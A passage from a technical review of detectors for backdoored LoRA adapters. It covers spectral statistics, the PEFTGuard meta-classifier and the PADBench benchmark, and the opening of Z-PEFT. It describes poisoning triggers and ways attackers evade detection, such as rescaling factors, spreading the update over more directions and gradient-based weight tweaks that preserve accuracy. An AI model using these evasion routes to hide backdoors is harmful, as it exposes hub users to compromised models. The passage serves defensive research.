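| Image classes in the training data (accuracy) | Putterman and colleagues | 49.6% | 90.4% | – |
| Sources of a language adapter's training data (accuracy) | Putterman and colleagues | 51.6% | 60.5% | – |
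| Forty facial attributes (AUROC) | Han and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Traits of a bird (AUROC) | Han and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Emotions in a training text (AUROC) | Han and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

On the image tasks, a network reading raw factors did about as well as chance at predicting which classes an adapter was trained on, while GL-net was right nine times out of ten. W2T and GL-net also predicted language adapters' scores on science questions well, with average errors of 0.32 and 0.43 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for the best network on raw factors.

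A plain network given the product BA also worked well, scoring 89.1% on the five facial attributes and 88.9% on the image classes. So most of the gain comes from removing the ambiguity, whichever method is used. Singular values alone, which are also invariant, did much worse at identifying image classes, at 65.6%. But they were by far the best at predicting how many classes the training data had contained, at 73.1% compared with 46.8% for GL-net.

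Neither GL-net nor W2T was tested on backdoors. Putterman and colleagues mention detecting harmful fine-tunes as a possible use but didn't test it. The 90% figures are a poor guide to how well these methods would detect backdoors, because a celebrity's face is in all 21 training images, whereas Lelle's backdoor became reliable with only about 4% of the training examples poisoned. The closest task to backdoor detection is probably identifying which sources went into a language adapter's training data, since each source is only part of the mixture. On that task, GL-net scored 60.5% and the best method, the plain network applied to BA, scored 62.5%, where chance is about 50%.

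### Learned latent spaces

Another approach is to have a network learn its own representation. An autoencoder is trained to compress its input into a shorter code and rebuild the input from that code. The set of possible codes is called its latent space. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on about 5,700 adapters for an image generator, each of which makes the generator produce images of one synthetic person.

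The resulting latent space is orderly. Adding random noise to an adapter's raw weights, scaled to three quarters of the usual spread among adapters, generally turned the generated face into meaningless texture, but noise of the same relative size in the latent space still gave a recognisable person. The researchers also put rank-1 and rank-2 adapters into one space by padding the smaller ones, which made the reconstructions worse. They measured error as the visible difference between images, where 0 means identical. It rose from 0.22 to 0.29 for rank-1 adapters and was 0.35 for rank-2 adapters.

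This approach has two weaknesses for scanning. First, the autoencoder takes the raw A and B matrices as input, so rewriting them without changing what the adapter does can still change its latent code. That may not matter much in a collection where every adapter comes from the same training procedure, but adapters on a hub come from many different ones. Second, an autoencoder learns to preserve what is common in its training set, and a backdoor may be a small, unusual detail that is lost in compression. Grävinghoff and colleagues did not test this, and their adapters all encode faces, so for now latent spaces are more useful for generating and editing adapters than for checking them.

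### Scaling constants

Everything so far has concerned BA, but the model adds (α/r)BA. The constant α is in the configuration file, not the weight file, and a scanner that ignores it can be fooled even if it is invariant to G. If an attacker multiplies B by 10 and divides α by 10, the model behaves as before, but every singular value of BA is ten times larger.

The multiplier α/r also varies among benign adapters. Han et al. used α = 27 and rank 8 for their image adapters, a multiplier of 3.375, and α = 16 and rank 8 for their language adapters, a multiplier of 2. Pitzalis et al. and Puertolas Merenciano et al. both define the update as BA, without the multiplier. Omitting it is harmless if all the adapters being compared have the same multiplier, and it never affects features that are ratios, such as the largest singular value's share of the total. For norms and raw singular values, a scanner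 of hub adapters should read α and r from each adapter's configuration and scale BA by α/r.

### Adapters with different ranks

The rank in the file can also be higher than the rank of BA. Adding eight columns of zeros to B and any eight rows to A turns a rank-8 adapter into a rank-16 one with the same BA, and doubling α keeps the multiplier the same. A scanner can detect this from the singular values, because eight of the 16 will be zero. To compare adapters of different ranks, it can pad the shorter list of singular values with zeros or keep only the first few values of each.

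Putterman and colleagues tested whether classifiers generalise to unseen ranks by training them on rank-4 adapters and testing them on ranks from 1 to 32. GL-net and the network that takes BA as input mostly generalised well, except at rank 1. The network that takes singular values as input did less well, even with padding.

### AdaLoRA and DoRA

QLoRA and LoRA+ need no special treatment. AdaLoRA's product is B·diag(E)·A, where diag(E) is the diagonal matrix of its strengths E, so leaving E out would give the wrong singular values. The scanner can multiply each column of B by its strength and then continue as usual, as Pitzalis and colleagues do.

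Adapters still differ statistically after they are converted to the same form. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained their detector without AdaLoRA examples and tested it on AdaLoRA adapters, the AUROC was 0.26. This is well below chance, so the detector tended to rank clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

DoRA is more awkward, because it also rescales each column to a learned length. If D is the diagonal matrix of the rescaling factors and I is the identity, the true change to W₀ is

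W₀(D − I) + (α/r)BAD

G still cancels because B and A appear only as a product. But the first term involves all of W₀, so the change usually has full rank and the QR shortcut no longer applies. The scanner must either load the base model and compute the full change, or score BA and use the learned lengths as extra inputs, as Putterman and colleagues suggest.

### What the raw factors record

Removing the ambiguity discards some information, because the raw factors partly reflect how the adapter was trained. In ordinary LoRA training B starts at zero, so changing A has no effect on the output at first, and the first training step changes only B. After a short run, A may still be close to its random starting point, and the ratio of norms depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. This may also explain why Lelle's ratio worked at all. If A has hardly changed, a large ratio mostly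 means a large B, and therefore a large BA.

Some training methods reduce this ambiguity. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise during training, with one learned noise level for each of the r components. It proves that, in the basic version of the method, if the noise levels all differ, the only rewritings that keep the noise in the required form are reorderings and sign flips of the components. The version used in practice also allows each component to be rescaled. Training therefore settles on a particular way of writing the update, whereas ordinary LoRA training does not favor any one way. In tests on two adapters, the method's ranking of components by importance was much closer to the SVD's than random rankings were.

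A defender could use such traces to check an adapter's stated history. If the author reports using standard LoRA training for a few hundred steps, but A looks nothing like random numbers, somebody has probably processed the file since. That is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence of an attack, because tools that compress or convert adapters can also rewrite the factors. An attacker who leaves the factors as training produced them would pass the check.

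The same traces can mislead anyone building a detector. If a researcher trains the benign adapters with one script and the backdoored ones with another, a classifier given the raw factors can score well just by detecting which script was used. Switching to ΔW reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the learning rate and the amount of training data also affect the size of the update. It is safer to train both classes with the same range of settings.

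## Scoring an adapter with a few spectral statistics

Once the updates are in a comparable form, a scanner has to turn their millions of numbers into one score. It can do this with little compute by reducing each update to a few statistics, mostly computed from its singular values, and checking whether they look more like those of benign adapters or backdoored ones. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a detector this way and reported perfect accuracy on three base models, though their test was considerably easier than judging an adapter from an unknown source.

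### Why a backdoor might concentrate the update

A backdoor that links one trigger to one response is a simple rule, whereas a useful skill such as answering science questions takes many different adjustments. The detector is based on the hypothesis that a simple rule needs only a few directions, so a backdoored adapter should have one or two unusually large singular values.

The way training works makes this plausible. When a model trains on a single input vector x, the correction to a weight matrix is proportional to gxᵀ, where g is a column that gives the direction in which the output should move to reduce the error. This correction has rank 1. If all the poisoned examples share a trigger and a target response, their x's have a component in common and their g's are similar, so the corrections pile up along one direction. Ordinary examples differ more from one another, and their corrections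 spread out. (LoRA adjusts B and A, not the full matrix, so this describes it only roughly.)

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Watch the Weights* that the top singular vectors of a weight change correspond to behaviours the model acquired during fine-tuning, including ordinary fine-tuning. In commercial models, their method detected a focus on mathematical problem solving, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A strong leading direction shows that the model learned something, but a benign adapter that teaches one narrow habit could easily have one too.

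Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also cite two works that are less relevant than they sound. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) studies the reverse problem, in which LoRA training on clean data fails to remove a backdoor already in the base model. It found that the largest singular values of these clean updates were far below those of the base model's weights, but this doesn't show what a malicious update looks like. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) found that poisoned images raised the top singular values of a matrix of a network's internal representations of its training images, but someone checking an adapter rarely has the training data.

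### The five statistics

Let S be the sum of an update's singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, σᵣ. The detector uses five statistics:

- The largest singular value, σ₁, is the strength of the strongest direction.
- The Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²), is the overall size of the update.
- Concentration, σ₁/S, is the strongest direction's share of the total.
- Entropy measures how evenly the total is spread. With pᵢ = σᵢ/S, it is −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ). It is 0 if one direction has everything and ln r if all r directions are equally strong.
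- Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance of ΔW's entries from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Entries that follow a bell curve give 3, and a few extreme values push it higher.

Here are the first four statistics for two made-up updates whose singular values both add up to 11:

| Singular values | Largest | Frobenius norm | Concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
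| 8, 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 8.19 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 3, 3, 3, 2 | 3 | 5.57 | 0.27 | 1.37 |

The hypothesis associates updates like the first with a backdoor. The second is spread almost evenly across its four directions, so its entropy is close to the maximum, ln 4 = 1.39. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions, which is 2.4 for the first update and 3.9 for the second.

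A backdoor may not change these statistics in the way the hypothesis predicts. Suppose the second update is the benign part of an adapter, and an attacker adds a weak backdoor along a new direction with strength 1. The singular values become 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Concentration falls from 0.27 to 0.25 and entropy rises from 1.37 to 1.55, so the backdoored update has a more even spectrum than the benign one.

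Kurtosis is the only statistic here that the singular values do not determine. For example, a 10 × 10 matrix with a single entry of 10 and zeros elsewhere has one non-zero singular value, 10, and a kurtosis of about 98. Multiplying a column by a row, each made of five 1s and five −1s, gives another 10 × 10 matrix whose only non-zero singular value is 10. Every entry of this matrix is 1 or −1, so its kurtosis is 1.

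The maximum entropy depends on the adapter's rank. An adapter with equal singular values has an entropy of 2.08 at rank 8 and 2.77 at rank 16. A scanner that compares adapters of different ranks has to allow for this, or its entropy score will partly reflect rank.

### Turning 20 numbers into a verdict

The current version of the detector reads only layer 21. It computes the five statistics for each of that layer's query, key, value and output attention matrices, which gives 20 numbers. The key matrix works with the query matrix to determine which words matter to each other, and the output matrix passes the result to the rest of the network. The scanner can compute most of the 20 numbers with little compute by using the QR shortcut.

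The detector then puts the 20 numbers on a common scale by subtracting each statistic's average in a calibration set and dividing by its standard deviation. If concentration averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an adapter with a concentration of 0.40 gets a standardised value of 2. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, combines the standardised values z₁ to z₂₀ into a score between 0 and 1:

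score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + … + w₂₀z₂₀))

It learns the constant b and the weights w from the calibration set, which contains adapters already labelled benign or backdoored.

The researchers hold back part of the calibration set and use it to choose the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which is the share of backdoored adapters caught minus the share of benign adapters wrongly flagged. A threshold that catches 95% and wrongly flags 2% has an index of 0.93, so they would choose it over one that catches 99% but wrongly flags 10%, which has an index of 0.89. The index gives the two rates equal weight, even though benign adapters presumably far outnumber backdoored ones on a hub.

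Because the weights w can be positive or negative, the classifier will use any consistent difference between the two groups, even if the backdoored group has unusually low concentration. High accuracy therefore shows that these statistics differ between the groups, but it is not evidence for the concentration hypothesis.

### The two versions and their results

The detector has two versions, and it matters which one a later paper tested. The original abstract of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* describes the first. A revision of the paper came out on April 8, 2026, and the revised detector also goes by the title *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. According to Pitzalis and colleagues, the first version combined the updates to the attention matrices in layer 21 before computing any statistics, which left five numbers per adapter instead of 20.

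| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per adapter | 5 | 20 |
| Attention matrices | Combined | Scored separately |
| Base models | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma-2-2B |
| Adapters | 400 benign, 100 backdoored | For each base model, 400 benign and 100 backdoored for calibration, then 50 and 50 for testing |
| Reported accuracy | 97%, with under 2% false positives | 100% |

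The adapters cover a reasonable range of legitimate tasks, including instruction following, school mathematics, question answering, coding and text classification. To make the backdoored ones, the researchers used two triggers and poisoned 1% to 5% of the training examples.

The first version's 97% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that called every adapter benign would have scored 80% on the same mix. If both published figures cover all 500 adapters, the detector made about 15 mistakes, at most seven of them false positives. It would therefore have missed at least about eight of the 100 backdoored adapters.

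The revised result is much better, but 50 benign test adapters per base model are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags almost 6% of benign adapters would still flag none of the 50 about one time in 20. Pitzalis and colleagues found that the detector ranked other attacks no better than chance, but they tested the five-number version, so their result does not directly contradict the revised figure.

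Such a small signature is fast to compute. In Pitzalis and colleagues' timing test, the first version took 1.45 minutes to extract the statistics from 850 training adapters and fit the classifier, or about a tenth of a second per adapter. The revised version requires more computation, but it still uses only four matrices.

### Which statistics carry the signal

A single statistic from one matrix can separate the two groups well, but the best choice of statistic and matrix changes with the base model, and no single statistic works on all three. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues keep all 20 statistics for this reason. Lelle's norm statistics have the same weakness. The one that worked perfectly on a small Qwen model was close to chance on a small Llama model.

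The base model also affects the statistics more than the backdoor does. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues averaged the five statistics over all the matrices in each of 2,104 adapters and measured how similar the resulting profiles were, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity was 0.322 between adapters for the same base model and −0.154 between adapters for different base models. Poisoning shifted the profile consistently within each model family, but backdoored adapters did not form a single cluster across families. Scanning adapters for a new base model therefore requires recalibrating the detector.

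They chose layer 21 after comparing several layers and ranks on a composite of four measures of how well the two groups separate. Each measure was rescaled so that the worst combination tested scored 0 and the best scored 1. At rank 16, the composite was 0.27 for layer 3, 0.07 for layer 9, 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27. Rank mattered less. At layer 21, the composite was 0.61 for rank 8 and 0.75 for rank 32. Because of the rescaling, these figures only compare the settings with each other, and 0.07 does not mean that detection at layer 9 was near chance.

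In one experiment, the researchers checked whether the backdoor takes over the leading direction. The attacker's target output in these adapters contains a word such as HACK. For the output matrix of layer 21 in the Llama model, they translated the leading direction into the 20 vocabulary items it promotes most and recorded the rank of the first HACK-like item, counting 21 if there was none. Benign adapters averaged 21. Backdoored adapters averaged 20.35 with 1% poisoning, 9.59 with 3% and 4.75 with 5%. The backdoor therefore takes over the leading direction with heavier poisoning, as the hypothesis predicts, but almost never with 1%, where the detector must be relying on something subtler.

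### What the perfect score depends on

The test adapters were not in the calibration set, but they had the same triggers, target output and training recipe as the adapters that were. The result shows that the detector can recognise further examples of an attack after calibration on 100 examples of it, but a hub user needs it to recognise attacks that were not used in calibration.

Statistics like these can also separate adapters by how they were trained, with no backdoor involved. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained 38 adapters for an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. Some came from ordinary fine-tuning on good responses. Others came from DPO, a method that trains on pairs of responses with one marked as better, and Paul reversed the preferences to make the model worse. A logistic regression on spectral features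 separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00. The groups differed in both training method and content, so that result alone is hard to interpret. But the classifier also perfectly separated two DPO groups that differed only in whether Paul had reversed preferences about harmlessness or helpfulness.

Paul also tested the classifier on harmful adapters made without training, by writing a direction taken from the model's internal activity directly into the LoRA matrices. The AUROC was 0.00, meaning that the classifier rated every one of them healthier than every DPO adapter. Their updates had an effective rank of 1, the most concentrated an update can be. These adapters were poor test cases because the models could no longer produce coherent text, but the result shows that a classifier with a perfect score on some adapters can fail badly on adapters made in a different way.

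Even with matched recipes, a detector might react to the trigger phrase rather than the backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) checked for this with control models. For each backdoored model, they trained another on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks vocabulary items by how strongly the weight change responds to them, and it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. The method had detected that the model learned to respond to the phrase, which a harmless adapter might also learn to do if, say, all its training documents began with the same heading. Adding such controls to the benign group would be a good test of the 20-number detector.

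Differences in training recipe can also cause false positives. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a different weight statistic, designed to identify the trigger, on small, fully fine-tuned models. The statistic wrongly flagged two of six clean models when their training recipe differed from that of the reference models. Rescaling every weight change to a typical size removed both false positives, and the method still detected every backdoor. Two of the five statistics in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector, the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm, also depend directly on the size of the weight change.

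A defender who follows the published design also needs 500 labelled adapters for each base model, 100 of them backdoored, and will probably have to train the backdoored ones. Khilar's method needs only about five clean fine-tunes of the base model. Many adapters modify only the query and value matrices, so half of the 20 numbers do not exist for them, and the defender would have to fit a separate detector to the remaining ten.

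Finally, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector. They say an informed attacker could train the adapter to spread the malicious update over more directions or matrices, but they expect this to weaken the backdoor, which may be too optimistic. When Khilar trained backdoored models with a penalty on the detection statistic, detection failed on all eight, while the backdoors still worked every time and accuracy on normal prompts did not change. Khilar tested a different statistic on full fine-tunes of a small model, so evading a detector that uses 20 numbers might weaken the backdoor or reduce accuracy more. But the detector checks only one layer, and an attacker could use all the others.

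## Training a classifier on whole adapters

The 20-number detector reads only one layer. A scanner can instead read the updates from all the layers and use a neural network to learn which differences matter. Such a network is a meta-classifier, a classifier whose inputs are the weights of other models. One example is PEFTGuard, which Sun and colleagues presented at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It is almost perfect on the kinds of attack it was trained on, but often no better than chance on others.

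A meta-classifier needs many correctly labeled adapters for training. Sun and colleagues therefore made 13,300 adapters and released them as a benchmark called PADBench.

### What PADBench contains

Each adapter comes from fine-tuning a base model on a random sample of a dataset. Poisoned examples make up 5% of the training data for the backdoored adapters. Most combinations of settings have 250 benign and 250 backdoored adapters.

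Three of the text datasets train a specific skill. IMDB contains film reviews to label as positive or negative, AG News contains news items to sort into four categories, and SQuAD contains questions to answer. On IMDB and AG News, Sun and colleagues used four attacks with different triggers:

- RIPPLES inserts a rare string of letters, such as "cf".
- InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence.
- Syntactic rewrites the text to fit a particular grammatical pattern.
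- StyleBkd rewrites the text in a biblical style.

Every trigger makes the backdoored model label a review "positive" or put a news item in the "World" category. For each of these two datasets, the four attacks share a single set of 250 benign adapters.

Two more datasets, toxic-backdoors-alpaca and toxic-backdoors-hard, train a model to follow instructions in general and to produce toxic text in response to a trigger. The trigger is a single odd word in the first dataset and a sentence mentioning Manchester United in the second.

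PADBench also covers five adapter types (LoRA, QLoRA, LoRA+, DoRA and AdaLoRA), ranks from 8 to 2048 and nine base models, two of which process images. But most of this variety comes from one dataset, toxic-backdoors-hard, which Sun and colleagues list for 8,300 of the 13,300 adapters. Good results across ranks, adapter types and base models are therefore mostly results on one trigger.

An adapter is labeled "backdoored" if its training data was poisoned, even if the backdoor doesn't always work. The average attack success rate is above 92% for the standard rank-256 LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B, but 47.9% for the adapters on Flan-T5-XL and only 11.2% for the AdaLoRA adapters. Sun and colleagues kept adapters with weak backdoors because a model that only occasionally produces toxic text is still a risk.

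### How PEFTGuard works

For a Llama-2-7B adapter, PEFTGuard computes the product BA for the query and value matrices in each of the 32 layers. It stacks the 64 resulting matrices in a fixed order into a 64 × 4096 × 4096 tensor.

The block is structured like a colour image, except that it has 64 grids of numbers instead of three (red, green and blue). PEFTGuard therefore begins with a convolutional layer, a standard component of image recognition, which slides a small window of learned weights across the block. At each position, the layer multiplies the numbers under the window by those weights and adds up the results. Dense layers, in which every unit receives every input, then combine the outputs to classify the adapter as benign or backdoored.

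The convolution is necessary because the block contains about 1.07 billion numbers. A dense layer with only 200 units would need about 215 billion weights to take the block as input, which is more than GPT-3 has. A convolutional layer needs far fewer because it reuses the same weights at every position. For example, an 8 × 8 window that spans all 64 matrices has 4,096 weights. Moving it eight places at a time reduces the 1.07 billion inputs to 262,144 outputs.

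Pooling is a simpler way to shrink the block because it takes the average or maximum of each region and has no weights to learn. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolution with average pooling, accuracy on AG News adapters fell from 98% to 50%, no better than chance. With max pooling, it was 89%.

This is probably because positive and negative entries cancel. Suppose one region of an update contains 5, −5, 5 and −5, and another contains four zeros. Both average 0. Max pooling gives 5 for the first and 0 for the second, but it would also give 5 for a region containing 5, 0, 0 and 0. A convolution with the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1 gives 20, 0 and 5 for the three regions. Two deeper networks did no better, reaching 96% and 98%.

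The size of the input also makes training slow. Pitzalis and colleagues found that the blocks for 850 training adapters would fill about 3.6 TB of memory, more than their machine had, so they had to load the adapters as needed. PEFTGuard got through the training set almost three times in 24 hours.

### Accuracy on familiar attacks

In the standard test, Sun and colleagues used 100 adapters for testing and 400 for training, including 40 for validation. They trained each classifier three times and averaged the results.

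PEFTGuard's accuracy was between 98% and 100% in almost every setting, including all 11 combinations of dataset and attack on Llama-2-7B, all five kinds of adapter and all seven language models. It was in the same range for an image classifier and for a model that answers questions about pictures. Accuracy was 100% whichever attention matrices the adapters modified, even if they modified only the query matrices.

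These figures are of limited use to a hub user because each classifier was tested on the same dataset, attack and kind of adapter it was trained on. Pitzalis and colleagues point out that a defender who doesn't know these things has no reliable way to choose the right specialised detector. The benign test adapters had also learned the same task as the backdoored ones, so the results don't show how often PEFTGuard would wrongly flag an adapter for a different task, such as writing poetry. As with the 20-number detector, 50 benign test adapters are too few to establish a low false positive rate.

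PEFTGuard did less well in an independent test on adapters for image generators. In *Customization under Fire* (2026), its best accuracy was 84% on attack targets it had seen in training and 78% on new ones. With only the query weights as input, its accuracy was 50%. At 84% accuracy, it caught every poisoned adapter but wrongly flagged about a third of the benign ones.

PEFTGuard needs few training examples. On toxic-backdoors-hard, it reached 97% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.995 with 100 adapters for training and 40 for validation, and 100% accuracy with 200 for training. This suggests that poisoning changes the weights in a way that is easy to detect, at least when everything else about the training is the same. In a simpler analysis that supports this, Sun and colleagues reduced the query weights of adapters for RoBERTa, a small language model, to two dimensions and found that the benign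 and backdoored adapters were partly separated in every layer.

### Comparison with older detectors

Sun and colleagues compared PEFTGuard with four older detectors that examine how a model behaves. The first test used RoBERTa adapters trained on IMDB, with a fixed sentence as the trigger:

| Detector | How it looks for a backdoor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | Generates text that may contain the trigger | 50% |
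| AttenTD | Tries neutral candidate triggers and looks for abnormal attention | 50% |
| PICCOLO | Searches for words to which the model is unusually sensitive | 76% |
| MNTD | Feeds the model a set of learned inputs and classifies its internal activity | 88% |
| PEFTGuard | Classifies the adapter's weights | 99% |

The second test used instruction-following adapters for Llama-2-7B. Only MNTD could be compared with PEFTGuard, because the other three methods need a model that chooses from a small set of labels. MNTD's accuracy fell to 51%, while PEFTGuard's was 100%.

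The comparison with T-Miner and AttenTD is not very informative. Sun and colleagues note that T-Miner was designed for an older type of network and that AttenTD only tries single words as triggers, whereas the trigger here was a sentence. PICCOLO has to search for an unknown trigger, while PEFTGuard was trained on hundreds of labelled adapters, half of them with this exact backdoor. MNTD is the fairest comparison because it also trains a meta-classifier, and its failure on instruction following is good evidence that inspecting the weights can work when inspecting the model's activity doesn't.

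### Transfer to other ranks and variants

A more demanding test is to train the classifier on one kind of adapter and test it on another. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on rank-256 LoRA adapters from toxic-backdoors-hard. Its accuracy stayed above 98% on ranks from 8 to 1024 and was 96% at rank 2048. It also reached 100% on QLoRA adapters and 99% on LoRA+ and DoRA adapters.

AdaLoRA was the exception, with an accuracy of 50% and an AUROC of 0.000. This AUROC means the classifier separated backdoored and clean adapters perfectly but ranked them in the wrong order. Pitzalis and colleagues' detector also tended to reverse the order on AdaLoRA, so the problem is not specific to PEFTGuard.

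Sun and colleagues suggest that the cause is AdaLoRA's changing rank, which may produce a different pattern in the weights. The backdoors are also weak, firing on only 11.2% of triggered inputs, which could contribute. But when PEFTGuard was trained on AdaLoRA adapters, it identified the backdoored ones with 100% accuracy. Poisoned training data evidently leaves a clear trace in AdaLoRA's weights even when the backdoor mostly fails, and that trace differs from the one in ordinary LoRA.

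Reversing the scores would fix this case, but only someone with labelled AdaLoRA adapters would know to do it, and they could train on those adapters instead. It is safest to disregard PEFTGuard's output for any variant missing from the training set.

### Transfer to unseen attacks

PEFTGuard transferred much worse between attacks. Sun and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of the four AG News attacks and tested each one on all four. The table gives the accuracy, with the AUROC in brackets.

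| Trained on | Tested on InsertSent | Tested on RIPPLES | Tested on Syntactic | Tested on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 98% (0.996) | 54% (0.851) | 54% (0.892) | 64% (0.965) |
| RIPPLES | 50% (0.670) | 100% (1.000) | 50% (0.722) | 50% (0.662) |
| Syntactic | 61% (0.845) | 57% (0.828) | 99% (0.998) | 95% (0.986) |
| StyleBkd | 50% (0.718) | 50% (0.795) | 50% (0.849) | 100% (1.000) |

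Only one of the 12 tests on an unseen attack gave an accuracy above 65%, and six gave exactly 50%. In PADBench, all four attacks share the same benign adapters, and the RIPPLES and StyleBkd classifiers made no mistakes when tested on the attacks they were trained on. If every test used the same benign adapters, these two classifiers must have labelled all of them correctly again. An accuracy of 50% would then mean that they also labelled every adapter backdoored with an unseen attack as benign.

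The AUROC figures are better than the accuracies. The InsertSent classifier, for example, scored StyleBkd adapters above benign ones 96.5% of the time, but most StyleBkd adapters still fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more, but a defender has no examples of an unseen attack to help set it.

Sun and colleagues improved these results by training on three attacks at once and adding two techniques. The first, contrastive training, trains the network to represent adapters with the same label similarly and adapters with different labels differently. A RIPPLES adapter and a StyleBkd adapter should therefore get similar representations, which encourages the network to rely on what the attacks have in common. The second technique averages the weights of three classifiers trained on the same data to make a single classifier.

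With both techniques, accuracy on the attack left out of training was 90% for RIPPLES, 91% for Syntactic, 93% for InsertSent and 95% for StyleBkd. But accuracy on the attacks in the training set fell to between 93% and 95% in three of the four cases.

Sun and colleagues also tested each technique separately, with Syntactic as the unseen attack. Accuracy was 68% with contrastive training alone, 74% with averaging alone, and 91% with both. With only two attacks in the training set instead of three, accuracy was between 50% and 59% even with both techniques. Adding averaging to contrastive training raised the AUROC only from 0.972 to 0.993, so averaging helped mainly by moving scores to the correct side of the threshold and did little to improve the ranking.

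These attacks are "unseen" only in a narrow sense. For all four classifiers, the test adapters had the same base model, task, rank and share of poisoned data as the training adapters, and every attack made the model answer "World". The classifiers may have learned to recognise weights that favour that answer, which would not help detect a backdoor that leaks passwords. The symposium's programme committee accepted the paper but listed as a concern whether the method would transfer to newer attacks and adapter types.

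### Altering an adapter to evade the classifier

An attacker could also adjust the weights of a finished adapter until the classifier labels it clean. Sun and colleagues tested this on IMDB adapters for Llama-2-7B. Adding random noise never worked, even when there was enough to damage the adapter. Their other methods calculate how each weight affects the classifier's score and shift the weights to lower that score. For these methods, they assumed a strong attacker who trains a copy of PEFTGuard on the same data with the same settings and adjusts the adapter to fool that copy.

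The PEFTGuard paper concludes that evading the detector hurts the attacker because it seriously damages the adapter. This conclusion holds for the crudest method, which changes the weights in a single large step. That method evaded detection 92% of the time, but average clean accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.45 and the average attack success rate fell to 0.14.

Methods that take many small steps did much better. Two of them evaded detection about 65% of the time, while average clean accuracy stayed at 0.97 and the average attack success rate fell to about 0.79. A user would therefore have seen no drop in normal performance.

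These averages combine the adapters that PEFTGuard caught with those that evaded it, so they do not show directly whether the backdoors in the evading adapters still worked. Evasion may have broken some of them, but the evading adapters must have had an average success rate of at least about 0.68. Even if the 35% that were caught all had a success rate of 1, the other 65% would need that average to bring the overall figure to 0.79.

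At a stronger setting, one of these methods evaded detection every time. Clean accuracy still averaged 0.97, and the attack success rate averaged 0.455 with a standard deviation of 0.481. That is close to 0.498, the largest standard deviation possible for values between 0 and 1 with that average. Somewhat under half of the backdoors must therefore have worked almost every time, and the rest almost never. The low average is not much of an obstacle for an attacker, who can test the adapters and publish only one that works.

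The results don't cover attackers who lack PEFTGuard's training data or attackers who train the adapter to evade detection from the start, as Khilar did with a different statistic.

Sun and colleagues also didn't test rescaling B and adjusting α to compensate. This would change PEFTGuard's input, because PEFTGuard uses BA without the multiplier α/r.

### A new classifier for each base model

PEFTGuard needs a separate classifier for each input size. One trained on Llama-2-7B adapters cannot take adapters for Llama-2-13B as input, because that model has more layers and larger matrices. Even if the sizes matched, the classifier would probably not transfer, because a given position in a weight matrix doesn't mean the same thing in base models that were trained separately. Scores such as Lelle's norms can be computed for any base model, but they don't transfer reliably either.

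Sun and colleagues tried shrinking the inputs from different base models to a common size. They say detection remained strong, but they give no figures and don't establish whether such a classifier would work on a base model that wasn't in its training set.

Each new base model therefore needs a new set of benign and backdoored adapters. The smallest set Sun and colleagues tested had 140 adapters, including those for validation. If each took an hour to train, training them all on one graphics card would take almost six days, and covering several attacks would take longer. A hub could justify that for a popular base model with thousands of adapters. Someone with a single adapter to check would probably do better running it and comparing its outputs with the base model's.

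## Testing a detector on unseen attacks and setting its threshold

Someone who downloads an adapter doesn't know which attack it might contain, so a detector is of limited use unless it also works on attacks that weren't in its training set. PEFTGuard often did no better than chance on such attacks. The user also has to choose a threshold without any examples of the unknown attack.

Pitzalis and colleagues designed their detector, Z-PEFT, for this situation and published it in August 2026. They call the problem zero-shot detection, in which the training adapters come from known conditions and the test adapters come from a new one, such as a new attack, rank or adapter type.

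### How Z-PEFT scores an adapter

Each layer's attention mechanism has several heads, which work in parallel and can relate words in different ways. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer, and each corresponds to 128 of the 4,096 rows in the query update and in the value update. Z-PEFT computes the singular values of each 128-row block separately, and does the same for the sum of the query and value blocks. A backdoor that changes only a few heads may barely affect the statistics of a whole matrix, but it should stand out in the blocks for those heads.

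Z-PEFT records 16 numbers for each block. Eight are the largest singular values. Three measure the size of the update: the sum of the singular values, the sum of their squares, and the square root of that second sum. Four measure how concentrated the update is: concentration, entropy, the effective number of directions, and the stable rank. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. Singular values of 8, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 67/64, or 1.05, while 3, 3, 3 and 2 give 31/9, or 3.44. The last number is the kurtosis of the singular values, whereas the 20-number detector uses the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW.

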